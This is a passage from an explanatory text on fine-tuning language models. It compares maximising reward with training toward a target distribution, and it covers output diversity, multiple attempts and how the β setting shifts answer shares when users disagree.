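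When asked 100 times for a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades and the original model named 18. On four tests of scientific ideas and creative writing, a measure of how much responses differed in meaning rose by 155.5%. Average pass@1 on seven general tests also rose, by 10.3 percentage points. The method increased variety beyond that of the original model, which penalties for departing from that model are not designed to do.

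### Which target suits which use

The case for maximising reward is strongest when a question has one checkable answer and the model gets one attempt. Sampling answers in proportion to their chance of being right is then less accurate than always giving the most likely answer, as it was for the randomised predictor that Yudkowsky criticised.

Varying the method helps when a model gets more than one attempt. Suppose exactly one of two methods will solve a problem, the first with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.4, and a checker recognises a correct solution. Trying the first method twice still succeeds only 60% of the time. Two independent attempts that each use the first method with probability 0.6 succeed 76% of the time, the highest rate possible for independent attempts with the same probabilities. As in the search for the cookie, memory works better than randomness, since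 a model with its failed first attempt in context would switch methods. Two parallel copies with different role numbers could also try one method each.

The case for specifying a distribution is strongest when a request has many equally good answers, such as a request for a shade of blue or a metaphor about time. Every mix of these answers has the same expected reward, and sampling noise during training may leave the model with only one of them. Someone who wants variety has to specify it in the target distribution or the reward. The original model's mix is a convenient default, but it may itself heavily favour one shade.

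When users disagree, a model that matches the usual target may not give each answer in proportion to the share of users who prefer it. In the earlier example, 55% of users prefer answer A and 45% prefer B. If the original model gives both answers equally often, lowering β from 1 to 0.1 moves the target from 55/45 to 88/12, as a lower temperature did for Alice. If the original model gives B twice as often as A, the target at β = 1 gives A only 38% of the time, although most users prefer it. A developer who wants the answers to reflect the users' shares would have to make those shares the target.
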